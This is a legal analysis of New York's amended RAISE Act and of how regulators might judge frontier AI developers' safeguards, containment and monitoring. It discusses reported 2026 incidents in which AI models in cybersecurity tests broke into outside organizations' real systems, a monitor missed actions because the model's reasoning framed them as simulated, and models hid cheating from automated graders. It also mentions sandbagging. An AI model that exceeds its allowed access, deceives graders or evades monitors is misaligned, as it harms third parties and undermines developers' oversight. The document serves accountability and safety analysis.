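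Those provisions would have supported cases much like the ones under the SHIELD Act. The Attorney General could have argued that a developer's safeguards were not appropriate, and the developer could not have answered simply by pointing to its own protocol. The bill also borrowed wording from data security law, requiring a developer's protocol to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for its models.

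The bill contained part of a test for reasonableness. When somebody used a model to cause harm, the harm was attributed to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. An enforcer would have had to identify that alternative, which is also the first step in the Sedona Conference's comparison of costs and harms.

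The earlier version of the Act would also have made evidence easier to get. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing, and the Attorney General could request the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The amended Act has neither provision. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments and to keep for five years anything they redact from a published document. The office may be able to subpoena more, but a subpoena would produce little if the developer never recorded how it ran a test.

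Governor Hochul signed the June bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her signing memo, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's article *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection resembles Wyndham's complaint about fair notice. A developer told to use "appropriate" safeguards cannot tell from that word how many tests to run or how much risk may remain.

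The legislature could have answered the objection by making the standard more specific, but it repealed the article and wrote a new one that is specific mainly about what developers must disclose. Another passage of the memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), refers to published frameworks with "standardized criteria to promote transparency". Neither passage singles out the safeguards duty, so the memo is weak evidence that Hochul objected to that duty in particular.

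The removal still matters in court. If the Attorney General argued that the amended Act implicitly requires adequate safeguards, a developer could reply that the legislature had passed such a requirement and then repealed it, and that reply would be hard to overcome.

### The four grounds for a penalty

Section 1427 of the Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer on four grounds.

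| Ground | What the Attorney General has to show | Does it reach the quality of safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| No compliant document | The developer did not publish or send a required document, or left out required content | No, only the quality of the description |
| False or misleading statement | The developer materially misled people about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework | Indirectly, if the statement is about how well the safeguards work |
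| Unreported incident | A critical safety incident occurred and the developer did not report it as required | No |
| Failure to follow its own framework | The developer did not do what its framework requires | Only as far as the framework sets a standard |

The first ground covers the framework, the transparency report that accompanies a new model, and the regular summaries of risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Because these documents must be "compliant", the Attorney General's office can examine their contents. A framework with no capability thresholds would fail, since the developer must describe how it defines and assesses them. But a framework could pass even if its thresholds are so high that no model is likely to reach them.

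The ban on misleading statements resembles the privacy-policy findings against Wegmans and Zoetop, but is more useful to an enforcer because it specifically covers catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards block nearly every attempt to get help with a biological weapon. The office could have experts test that claim, which would also test the safeguards. It could do much less about a developer that says only that it takes safety seriously.

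The incident ground covers only reporting. A developer complies if it reports an incident on time and can be penalized if it reports late, whatever the quality of its safeguards. A report might still lead the office to evidence on another ground, much as a breach notice can start a SHIELD Act investigation.

Some summaries of the law omit the fourth ground. Hochul's announcement, reposted in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, mentions only cases over missing reports and false statements. The omission is important because the fourth ground is the only one that concerns how a developer runs its safety work, rather than what it discloses.

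How much the Attorney General can judge on this ground depends on the developer's wording. A promise to have outside experts test every model is easy to check, like Illuminate's promise to close departing employees' accounts. A promise to apply "adequate" mitigations is harder to check but could reveal more, because a court would have to decide whether the mitigations were adequate. The developer would have voluntarily restored the kind of standard that the legislature removed. Its lawyers will probably notice this and prefer narrower promises.

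Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue line must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but Section 1427 provides penalties only against larger ones.

### A weak framework followed exactly, and a strong one broken once

Suppose a large developer's framework commits it to one test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Before each release, the developer will ask the model 50 written questions once, and add safeguards if it answers more than 45 correctly. The framework explains this clearly and covers the other required subjects in similar detail. The developer runs the test, publishes the score and releases the model.

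An expert might consider the test almost worthless, since a model could fail it and still help somebody who asked better questions. But the developer has published what it had to, told the truth and done what it promised. Unless the developer fails to report a reportable incident, section 1427 gives the Attorney General no ground for a penalty. Under the June bill, the office could have argued that the safeguards were not appropriate before anyone was hurt.

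A second developer might promise four weeks of testing by two outside teams before every release. If one team runs late and the company releases a model after three weeks, it has failed to follow its framework, even though its testing is still far more thorough than the first developer's. A false statement must be *materially* false to violate the Act, but the Act sets no such threshold for breaking a framework, so under its text a single lapse is enough.

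The quality of the testing could still affect the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The second developer could present evidence that the missing week added little risk, and the Attorney General's office could decide that the lapse wasn't worth a lawsuit. Even so, the Act exposes the more careful company to a penalty but not the other. Under the June bill, the second developer could still have been exposed, because the bill required developers to implement their protocols, but the first would have been exposed too.

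This gives developers a reason to promise less, much as Data Protection Report raised the concern that the EyeMed findings would discourage partial security measures. The problem is worse under the AI law because the developer writes the standard that the office will enforce. Publication gives developers a reason to promise more, since customers and researchers can compare frameworks and criticize a poor one. Illinois will also require independent safety compliance audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would find nothing wrong with the 50-question quiz.

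A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The Act doesn't require the new version to be as protective as the old one or the justification to be convincing. The second developer might cut its testing period to three weeks just before the release, publish the change later, and argue that it had followed the framework then in force. The Attorney General could reply that the developer must comply with its published framework, which still promised four weeks at the time of the release. The Act does not clearly settle which argument is right. The Attorney General could more easily act against a false justification, as a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

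### Ways back to adequacy within the Act

The word "adequacy" appears once in the list of subjects the framework must cover. A developer must describe in detail how it reviews "assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer judges whether the mitigations are adequate, and the Attorney General can check whether the developer described a review process and followed it.

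The office could argue for a stricter reading of the words "in detail". A framework that says only that senior staff will consider whether the mitigations are adequate leaves out what evidence they will look at and what would make them delay a release. If a court agreed that this is not detailed enough, the developer would have to publish its criteria and follow them, but the office could not choose those criteria.

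The developer must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry consensus best practices". This is the closest the Act comes to setting an outside benchmark, and the Attorney General cited no such benchmark against EyeMed. The office could argue that a developer that ignores a well-established standard has not incorporated it. The developer could answer that the Act only requires it to describe how it *handles* standards, so explaining why it rejected one is enough. The developer's reading seems more natural in a law about disclosure, though "incorporating" suggests that it should adopt at least some of them.

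The defence for honest mistakes could lead a court to look further into the quality of a developer's testing. It applies if the developer honestly believed its statement and the statement was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and this turns out to be wrong. To decide whether the statement was reasonable, a court would have to ask what tests the developer had run and whether they could have detected the ability, which is very close to asking whether the testing was adequate.

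The Attorney General can use this route only against a materially false or misleading statement, and it is hard to prove that a company understated the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. A cautious developer can also make narrower claims, such as "The model answered 31 of 50 questions correctly", which may be true even if the questions are poor. Large developers' transparency reports must still summarize their assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If a developer knew that its test missed an obvious danger and left this out of the summary, the Attorney General could argue that the summary was misleading.

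The legislative finding on "due care" is a weaker basis for a case, especially because its declared intention is "to create more transparency". A court could use the finding to choose between two readings of "in detail", or to decide how severe a violation was, but it would have trouble using the finding to restore a duty the legislature had just repealed.

Another finding in the New York State Senate text describes publishing frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already established. This finding may be more useful outside the Act, since someone suing a developer for negligence could cite it as evidence of industry custom if the developer had no framework.

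Such a lawsuit would be possible because, under section 1424, the Act's duties add to those developers already have and do not limit existing rights or remedies. Private individuals cannot sue for a violation of the RAISE Act, but someone a model had helped to injure could still try to bring a negligence claim. The court would then have to consider what reasonable care required. Section 1427 expressly allows the developer to argue that someone else was responsible. But the Attorney General would not control the case, and it would normally come only after the harm.

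### What regulations could add

Section 1429 allows DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, to adopt rules that implement the Act "as needed". DWT calls this authority broad and notes that California's similar law gives its state agency no such general power. The Department has also written technical rules before, such as Part 500. Could it write a rule requiring reasonable safeguards for AI models?

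DIGIT might base this power on the general words at the start of section 1429, arguing that if the Act is meant to manage catastrophic risk, a minimum level of protection helps to implement it. Almost everything else weighs against the power. A rule has to implement the Act's provisions, which are mostly about disclosure. The additional requirements mentioned in section 1429 concern reporting and publication, such as providing information after an incident or sending frameworks to DIGIT. The examples don't include a test that every developer must run or a maximum level of risk.

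New York's courts have also limited agencies that fill gaps left by the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor smoking restrictions because a health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer would have a good argument that imposing a general safeguards duty is also the legislature's choice, especially since the legislature passed one and then repealed it. A free-standing rule imposing that duty would probably fail.

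Even if the rule survived, section 1427 might not provide a penalty for breaking it. The section penalizes missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from the developer's framework, and poor safeguards are none of these. DIGIT could try to get around this by requiring every framework to include a particular safeguard. A framework without it would then not comply, and a developer that included it would have to apply it. A court would still have to decide whether this requirement was really a rule about disclosure.

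DIGIT would have a stronger case for requiring more precise frameworks. The first version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453* of March 2025, required protocols to be specific enough for the developer or a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. It also required an annual independent audit. Both provisions were gone by June. A regulation restoring the specificity requirement would fit well with the duty to describe things "in detail" and would make the fourth penalty ground much easier to enforce. It would not help with the company that has the 50-question quiz, because that company's promises are already precise.

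The Department's early work has concentrated on filing. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November 2026, describes a registration portal and guidance that makes summaries of internal risk due thirty days after each calendar quarter ends. In September, Hochul said the state was considering additions to the law, including "kill switches" to isolate or shut down an out-of-control advanced model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). A kill-switch requirement would be a substantive safeguard, but a specific one, closer to a rule requiring multi-factor authentication than to a general duty of care.

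The state will also have scientists who can judge whether a framework is any good. More than 80 will contribute to the new research centre at Binghamton University, which will test advanced AI systems. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it will be largely unable to study unreleased models. Its researchers could conclude that a developer's tests are too weak, and the Attorney General might use their work as expert evidence, but their opinion would not make weak testing a violation of the RAISE Act.

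### Unfair practices under section 349

Section 349, the state's general consumer protection law, offers another route that doesn't depend on what a developer has published. Hochul signed the law extending it beyond deceptive practices to unfair and abusive ones on 19 December 2025, the same day she signed the original RAISE Act, according to Sheppard's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act Expanding State Consumer Protection Law*. The extension took effect on 17 February 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful*.

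To show that a practice is unfair, the Attorney General has to establish three things:

1. The practice causes substantial injury or is likely to.
2. The injury is not reasonably avoidable.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

"Substantial injury" has the same meaning as in the Federal Trade Commission Act, except that New York also counts injury to people who are not consumers (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349* has the text). The FTC applied nearly the same test to Wyndham's data security, and the Third Circuit allowed that case to proceed even though hackers had caused the harm. A New York court could therefore consider that precedent if a developer blamed the criminals who misused its model.

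The second condition would often be the easiest to meet. People killed in a biological weapon attack would have had no say in how a developer tested its model. Many would never have used the model, so the extension beyond consumers matters.

The third condition depends on what counts as the practice. If the complaint is that the company released the model without a particular safeguard, the relevant benefit is only what users gained from its absence. If proper testing would have taken another month, that benefit is mainly a month's earlier access. A developer would point instead to everything its model does for users, from writing software to helping with medical research, but few safeguards would look worth having if the alternative were no model at all. Comparing the model with and without the one safeguard seems fairer, and the Sedona Conference proposed the same comparison for an added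 control in data security.

The first condition is the most serious obstacle in a case about catastrophic risk. Suppose a release creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives, which would justify an expensive precaution under Hand's formula. But a judge might not accept that an injury with a 0.1% chance is "likely". The Attorney General could argue that a smaller chance should be enough when the possible harm is so large. That argument makes sense as an account of risk, but it is harder to fit to the wording. The probability would also be difficult to prove.

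Weak safeguards could meet the test more easily if they had already caused ordinary damage. Legal 500 reports that a few states have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that unexpectedly got into other companies' websites, and that these states have generally relied on consumer protection laws. In such a case, the office could show what the agent did and ask what controls would have stopped it, much as it does after a data breach. It would still have to show that the injury was substantial.

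Lawmakers had more familiar targets in mind when they widened section 349. National Law Review mentions nursing homes that sue dead residents' relatives without any legal basis, and debt collectors that keep a senior's exempt Social Security benefits. But the test is worded generally, and the FTC successfully defended its use of similar words for data security. Both points weaken the argument a developer could make that testing an AI model has nothing in common with these practices.

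The ban on abusive practices is less likely to help. It applies when a business makes it significantly harder for people to understand what it is selling them, or exploits them unfairly, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *Fostering Affordability and Integrity through Reasonable (FAIR) Business Practices Act*. The ban could apply to a company that hid a known danger from its customers, but it is a poor fit for one whose safeguards failed to protect people who were not its customers.

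A developer's best general argument would be that the legislature dealt with AI safety in the RAISE Act and chose not to require adequate safeguards, so the Attorney General should not use a consumer law to impose that duty. Section 1424 is a strong reply because it preserves remedies under existing law, and the wider section 349 was already in force when Hochul signed the RAISE amendment in March 2026. The legislature could have exempted frontier developers from section 349 but did not, so its removal of one AI-specific duty is weak evidence that it wanted to protect them from a general law.

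### What federal action would leave in place

The RAISE Act may also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not itself displace any of these laws. Displacing one would take further action by an agency or a court. In December 2025 DWT identified two constitutional arguments the federal government might use. One is that New York violates the First Amendment by compelling developers to speak. The other is that its requirements interfere with interstate commerce by dictating how a developer manages a model it offers everywhere.

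The March 2026 amendments may have made the speech argument more important. A duty to have appropriate safeguards mainly regulates conduct. The amended Act relies much more on requiring companies to publish frameworks, reports and justifications, so a successful First Amendment challenge would remove most of what the Attorney General could enforce. Under the Act, if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, but the fourth penalty ground might have little left to apply to without a published framework.

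Congress could displace the RAISE Act more directly. Crowell & Moring wrote in late November 2026 that the incoming congressional majorities were promising federal legislation on AI. The FRONTIER Act would block much of what the RAISE Act requires but leave generally applicable laws, such as section 349, in place. If Congress passed the bill in that form, the Attorney General could lose the power to penalize a developer for breaking its own framework but could still argue that the developer's safeguards were unfairly weak. The office would have to prove this without the frameworks and test summaries that the RAISE Act would have made developers publish.

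## Judging a developer's security, containment and monitoring

The New York settlements mostly concern computers that hold something valuable, accounts with access to those computers, and logs of activity on them. An AI developer has all of these, so the Attorney General's questions about data security apply to it with little change. Containment means keeping a model that can use tools inside the environment where the developer runs it. The questions need more adaptation here because such a model, unlike a customer database, could take actions that get it out of that environment.

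### Questions for an investigator

The table rephrases the grounds that recur in the settlements as questions for a developer. The last column gives the closest topic in section 1421(1) of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate text), which lists what a large frontier developer's framework must cover.

| Settlement ground | Question for the developer | Record that would answer it | Framework topic |
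|---|---|---|---|
| Weak login protection | Could someone with one stolen password copy a model's weights? | Authentication settings and login records for systems that store weights | (g) Security of unreleased weights |
| Outdated or excessive access | Which people and automated accounts can reach the weights, and do they still need to? | Access lists with dates of approval, review and removal | (g) |
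| No inventory | Where are all the copies of the weights, and all the environments in which models can use tools? | Inventories of both, and the scans that check them | (g); (j) Risks from internal use |
| Material kept too long | Why do copies of old or experimental models remain on research systems? | Storage and deletion records | (g) |
| Settings left open | Who checked that a test environment was sealed, and when? | Results of checks made before the tests | (j); (e) Use of third parties to assess risk |
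| Weak vendor oversight | Who was responsible for isolating the model, and did the developer verify the vendor's work? | Contract, vendor's configuration and security assessments | (e) |
| Thin or short-lived logs | Can the developer reconstruct what a model did and which outside systems it contacted? | Transcripts, network logs and retention settings | (h) Incident response; (j) |
| Alerts that nobody acted on | Who receives an alert, and can that person stop the model? | Alert history and response times | (h); (j) |
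| Ignored warnings | Who knew about earlier signs of trouble, and what did they decide? | Incident tickets, audit reports and messages to managers | (h); (i) Internal governance |
| Slow or incomplete response | When did the developer stop the activity and tell the people affected, and how did it work out the scope? | Incident timeline and search methods | (h) |

A poor answer would lead to a penalty only if it also fell under one of the grounds in section 1427.

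Congressman Greg Casar (2026) has already put some of these questions to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a September 2026 letter, he asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound network traffic from the company's test environments, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. He complained that the company's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed the point. The Attorney General would be in a stronger position because the office can issue subpoenas.

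The comparison with data security is closest for model weights, which are files that a thief needs an account or a flaw to reach, just as with a customer database. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort, begun in April, that treated weights and customer data together, in part by reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing either. The possible harm is different because a developer can't recall a stolen copy of its weights the way a customer can change a stolen password. It therefore seems fair to expect stronger protection for weights than for EyeMed's mailbox.

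Topic (g) covers only the unauthorized modification or transfer of *unreleased* weights. According to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorized group had gained access to its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's environment. An investigator would want to know who had given the vendor's users access and how Anthropic checked that access. But if the group used the model without copying its weights, the incident would fall outside topic (g), even though the group might have been able to do a lot of damage.

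### Anthropic's misconfigured tests as a hypothetical finding

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that in each test a model had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden information. The test environment belonged to Irregular, a cybersecurity lab that tests models for Anthropic, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

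Section 899-bb would fit this case poorly, because it protects information that a business owns or licenses, and the database belonged to somebody else. But if a law required a developer's containment to be reasonable, would the Attorney General's method show that Anthropic's was unreasonable?

The general danger was easy to foresee, because Anthropic was asking capable models to attack computers and any real computer within reach was a possible target. The specific mistake was harder to foresee, because another company had built the environment and neither company knew about the open connection. But a company can see the value of checking the settings without predicting which one will be wrong. Anthropic had a particularly good reason to check them because, as it later acknowledged, it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

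Anthropic used stronger protection elsewhere, but not every comparison with it is fair. Its publicly available models run with classifiers, automated filters that block prohibited activity, and Anthropic says these would have stopped the intrusions. It deliberately switched them off for the tests because they would have blocked the hacking that the tests were meant to measure. When Anthropic later ran its classifiers over the records as part of an assessment of the models' behaviour, they triggered almost as soon as they processed the test instructions, so an enforcer who argued that Anthropic should have left them on would in effect be objecting to the test itself.

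Monitoring is a better comparison. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it usually ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. It was also monitoring its internal coding agents and using its models to look for weaknesses in its own test environments. Anthropic wrote that these efforts had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". Real-time monitoring need not prevent a model from showing its abilities. There was also time to intervene, since each affected run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

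Even so, a finding that Anthropic should have monitored the tests would be too general. Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of the three incidents. Its new monitors, which can block a model's actions, caught the behaviour reliably. But a system that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation, which led the monitor to pass them. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half. An enforcer would therefore have to specify what kind of monitoring was missing. Otherwise, the finding could have the same weakness as the EyeMed password finding, where the better safeguard might have made no difference.

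In July Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts its first search had missed, so that intrusion had gone unnoticed for more than six months. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, but this doesn't establish that the internet connection stayed open throughout. A careful finding on the length of the failure would give the dates of the intrusions without claiming continuous exposure.

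Anthropic's records were much better than those in most of the New York cases. It still had the transcripts, so it could search 141,006 test runs in July and, after finding the January incident, about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. The wider search found no other case as serious. The problem was that Anthropic had not searched sooner. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says that "[l]ogs no one queries are archaeology." Illuminate also had evidence that nobody read, but its tool had already flagged the suspicious events, whereas Anthropic would have had to search for them.

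Network logs might have been more useful than transcripts. If a supposedly sealed machine contacts an outside address, the log shows the open connection, and no one has to interpret the model's reasoning to find it. Anthropic accepted that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that at least one of them had network logs.

The company moved quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all cyber tests that day, found the three incidents by the next day and sent notices on 27 July. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

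Anthropic then asked outside testers to verify that an environment is sealed before every test, state in the prompt which systems are off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. By 31 August, less than six weeks after it stopped external cyber tests, it had resumed them under these practices. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also covers this change. The quick resumption is good evidence that the measures were feasible, though a court might not let an enforcer use later improvements to prove fault. Checking the settings is probably cheap, but watching thousands of long runs costs more, so an enforcer would need to show that the reduction in risk was worth the cost.

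Written in the style of the findings that the New York Attorney General made against EyeMed, a hypothetical finding might read:

> The company ran tests in which it instructed AI models to break into computers. It relied on a contractor's network settings to keep the tests away from real systems and did not adequately verify those settings. It generally did not monitor these tests as they ran, although it monitored some other high-risk tests in this way. In at least four incidents from January 2026, models gained access to outside organizations' systems. The company did not discover this until July and August.

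The criticism about verification seems sound, because checking the settings would have been a small burden compared with the risk. The monitoring criticism is also reasonable, provided the enforcer explains how the monitored tests resembled the unmonitored ones. If the monitored tests were much more dangerous, Anthropic could have had a good reason to monitor them first.

The finding also leaves out Irregular. If responsibility depends on control, as it seems to have done between BCHP and XTIUM, Anthropic and Irregular might share it. Irregular built this environment, while Anthropic chose the models, removed their usual safeguards and held the transcripts. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible approach to repairs, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. The RAISE Act's duties would apply to Anthropic as the developer, and probably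 not to Irregular.

Most of these facts come from Anthropic's own accounts. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report METR published about Anthropic on 5 November was separate from this investigation and concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research.

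Wegmans' open storage containers are the nearest New York comparison to Anthropic's case. In both cases a setting was wrong and nobody caught it. Wegmans looked only after a researcher messaged it, and Anthropic only after a disclosure by its competitor OpenAI. Wegmans kept poorer records and responded more slowly, and its exposure lasted more than three years.

There was no evidence that anyone had opened Wegmans' containers, while Anthropic's models did get into real systems. An open container causes harm only if a stranger happens to find it, whereas an open connection in a hacking test is available to a model instructed to look for weaknesses, and developers run such tests many thousands of times. Each day of exposure is therefore much riskier, and a few months can be a worse failure than Wegmans' three years.

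### The incidents under the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act does not apply to these events because they all happened before its effective date. Even if it had been in force, Anthropic's incidents would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents.

The models carried out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which is one kind of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the harm fell far short of the definition's threshold, and Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries. At that level of harm, the incidents could have been reportable only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Anthropic found biased reasoning and reckless behaviour, but no attempts to evade oversight.

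OpenAI's incident, also in July 2026, comes closer. Its models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders. The Attorney General could argue that this was deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The Act's exception for tests designed to provoke deception would be hard to invoke because these tests measured hacking ability.

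OpenAI could reply that the attempts it observed did not alter the logs its monitors saw, and that there was little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. It could also deny that the behaviour met the Act's requirement of showing a materially increased catastrophic risk. That denial would be awkward because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

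The high threshold for reporting has a drawback. OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, where it found intrusions that nobody else had noticed. The RAISE Act would probably not have required Anthropic to report them, and if Anthropic had kept quiet, other developers would have had one less reason to check their own tests.

The Act also doesn't clearly cover tests at an outside company. Giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. The Act doesn't define "internal use", so a test in a contractor's environment may not count as internal use either. Topic (e) requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but doesn't mention the security of the environments they use. A developer could therefore cover all ten topics without explaining who checks that a contractor's test environment is sealed.

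In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' behaviour, partly because the models had reasoned that their targets were simulated. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. If the ban on misleading statements had applied, and if the July statement had concerned catastrophic risk at all, Anthropic would have had a good case for the good-faith defence, because it had presented the account as its current understanding, promised updates and then published a correction. Penalizing a company for an early account that it later corrected would encourage others to say nothing until their investigations were over.

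### OpenAI's monitoring and the inference from partial coverage

OpenAI had long monitored the "chain of thought" of some of its models, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a model's written reasoning about its task. OpenAI says it had focused this monitoring particularly on models doing internal coding work, not on research workloads such as tests. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools.

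Under the Attorney General's reasoning about EyeMed, OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents would count against it, because it shows that OpenAI knew what monitoring was for and was able to do it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI should also have monitored models in cybersecurity tests, since they could use tools too.

As with EyeMed's VPN and mailbox, the argument depends on whether the two settings are comparable. OpenAI could say that its coding agents work with the company's real software, while its test environments were supposed to be isolated. It might reasonably have thought that monitoring the coding agents would do more good. But the models in the tests had fewer safeguards, and OpenAI had asked them to find and exploit flaws. Isolation was a good reason to put off monitoring the tests, but only as long as OpenAI could rely on it.

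There were signs that it could not. They came before the main intrusion into Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw a model communicating in an unauthorized way and cases of prohibited internet access.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it.
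- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after the models' activity had disabled an internal service. It made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response did not understand how significant the models' communications were. That may explain why they let the tests resume, but it is also a failure of incident response, because the company had information that did not reach the people who needed it. The warnings were more specific than Illuminate's, because they came from the same research infrastructure and concerned the same kind of behaviour.

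Before late May, OpenAI could plausibly defend monitoring its coding agents first, but after 5 July it is much harder to defend restarting the tests without this monitoring. The warnings are better evidence against OpenAI than the fact that it was monitoring its coding agents.

OpenAI may have had enough time to extend the monitoring before its models regained internet access on 8 July, about six weeks after the first signs in late May. After linking its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, it took just over five weeks to report that it had introduced chain-of-thought monitoring across training and tests for its frontier models. But it was then responding to an emergency and using significantly more computing power for monitoring, so the later pace doesn't prove that a reasonable company would have moved as fast in May.

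OpenAI says that its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the monitoring would have had a large benefit. But before making this claim, OpenAI had investigated the incident and adjusted its monitoring to recognize this type of behaviour, so success on this incident is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch a new one.

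An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the responders let the test continue. Similarly, human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. An enforcer could check this much more easily than a general promise to respond appropriately.

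### The objection about early adopters

The worry that the EyeMed findings discourage partial safeguards applies to AI monitoring too. If a developer monitors its coding agents, an enforcer can compare the developer's tests with that monitoring. It would be perverse to treat a developer more leniently because it monitors nothing and so offers no such comparison.

To avoid this, the investigator should recognize that partial coverage can show that a company knew about a safeguard and was able to use it, but not that the company was wrong to leave a gap. To establish that the gap was wrong, the investigator should ask how dangerous the uncovered activity was and why the company had not reached it yet. A dated plan that ranks activities by risk would be good evidence in the company's favor, especially if the company was following the plan and changed the order when it received a warning.

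A company with no monitoring should then be judged more harshly, because it can't show any progress. An enforcer could use the monitoring systems of the company's competitors to prove that monitoring was feasible, even if too few competitors had adopted it to establish an industry custom.

The objection is much weaker when a gap was not part of any rollout. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic had already built the safeguard and was using it against the same danger, so the comparison is closer than the one between coding agents and tests. Anthropic might answer that contractors are easier to identify and supervise than the public. That would be a reason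 to treat them differently, but an investigator should ask whether anyone at the company had decided to do so, since eleven months is a long time to leave a gap open by accident.

Under the RAISE Act, a developer that adopts a safeguard early can also protect itself through the wording of its framework. If it promises to monitor every model connected to tools, it breaks that promise as soon as it misses one. If it instead lists the activities it monitors now and gives dates for the rest, it can introduce the safeguard gradually without breaking its framework, as long as it meets the dates.

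## Judging dangerous-capability tests and release decisions

An investigator can check whether a developer sealed its test environment by looking at the network settings. It is harder to tell whether the developer learned enough about a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it. Researchers often disagree about how to measure those abilities, and New York law doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

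### The judgements behind a release

A developer has to make several judgements before releasing a model. The hypothetical company that tests its model with a 50-question quiz on biological weapons, and adds safeguards only if the model gets more than 45 answers right, could get all of those judgements wrong.

The developer can't test for every danger, so it normally works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and tests for the abilities this would take. The choice of tests matters because a model that does badly on a test of one ability might still be very good at another, such as breaking into computers.

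The developer also has to find out what the model can do at its best, which researchers call elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may leave questions unanswered that it could answer correctly. It may do better with a search tool, more computing time or a more skilful questioner. Some models may underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. A low score on one run of a quiz is therefore weak evidence of safety.

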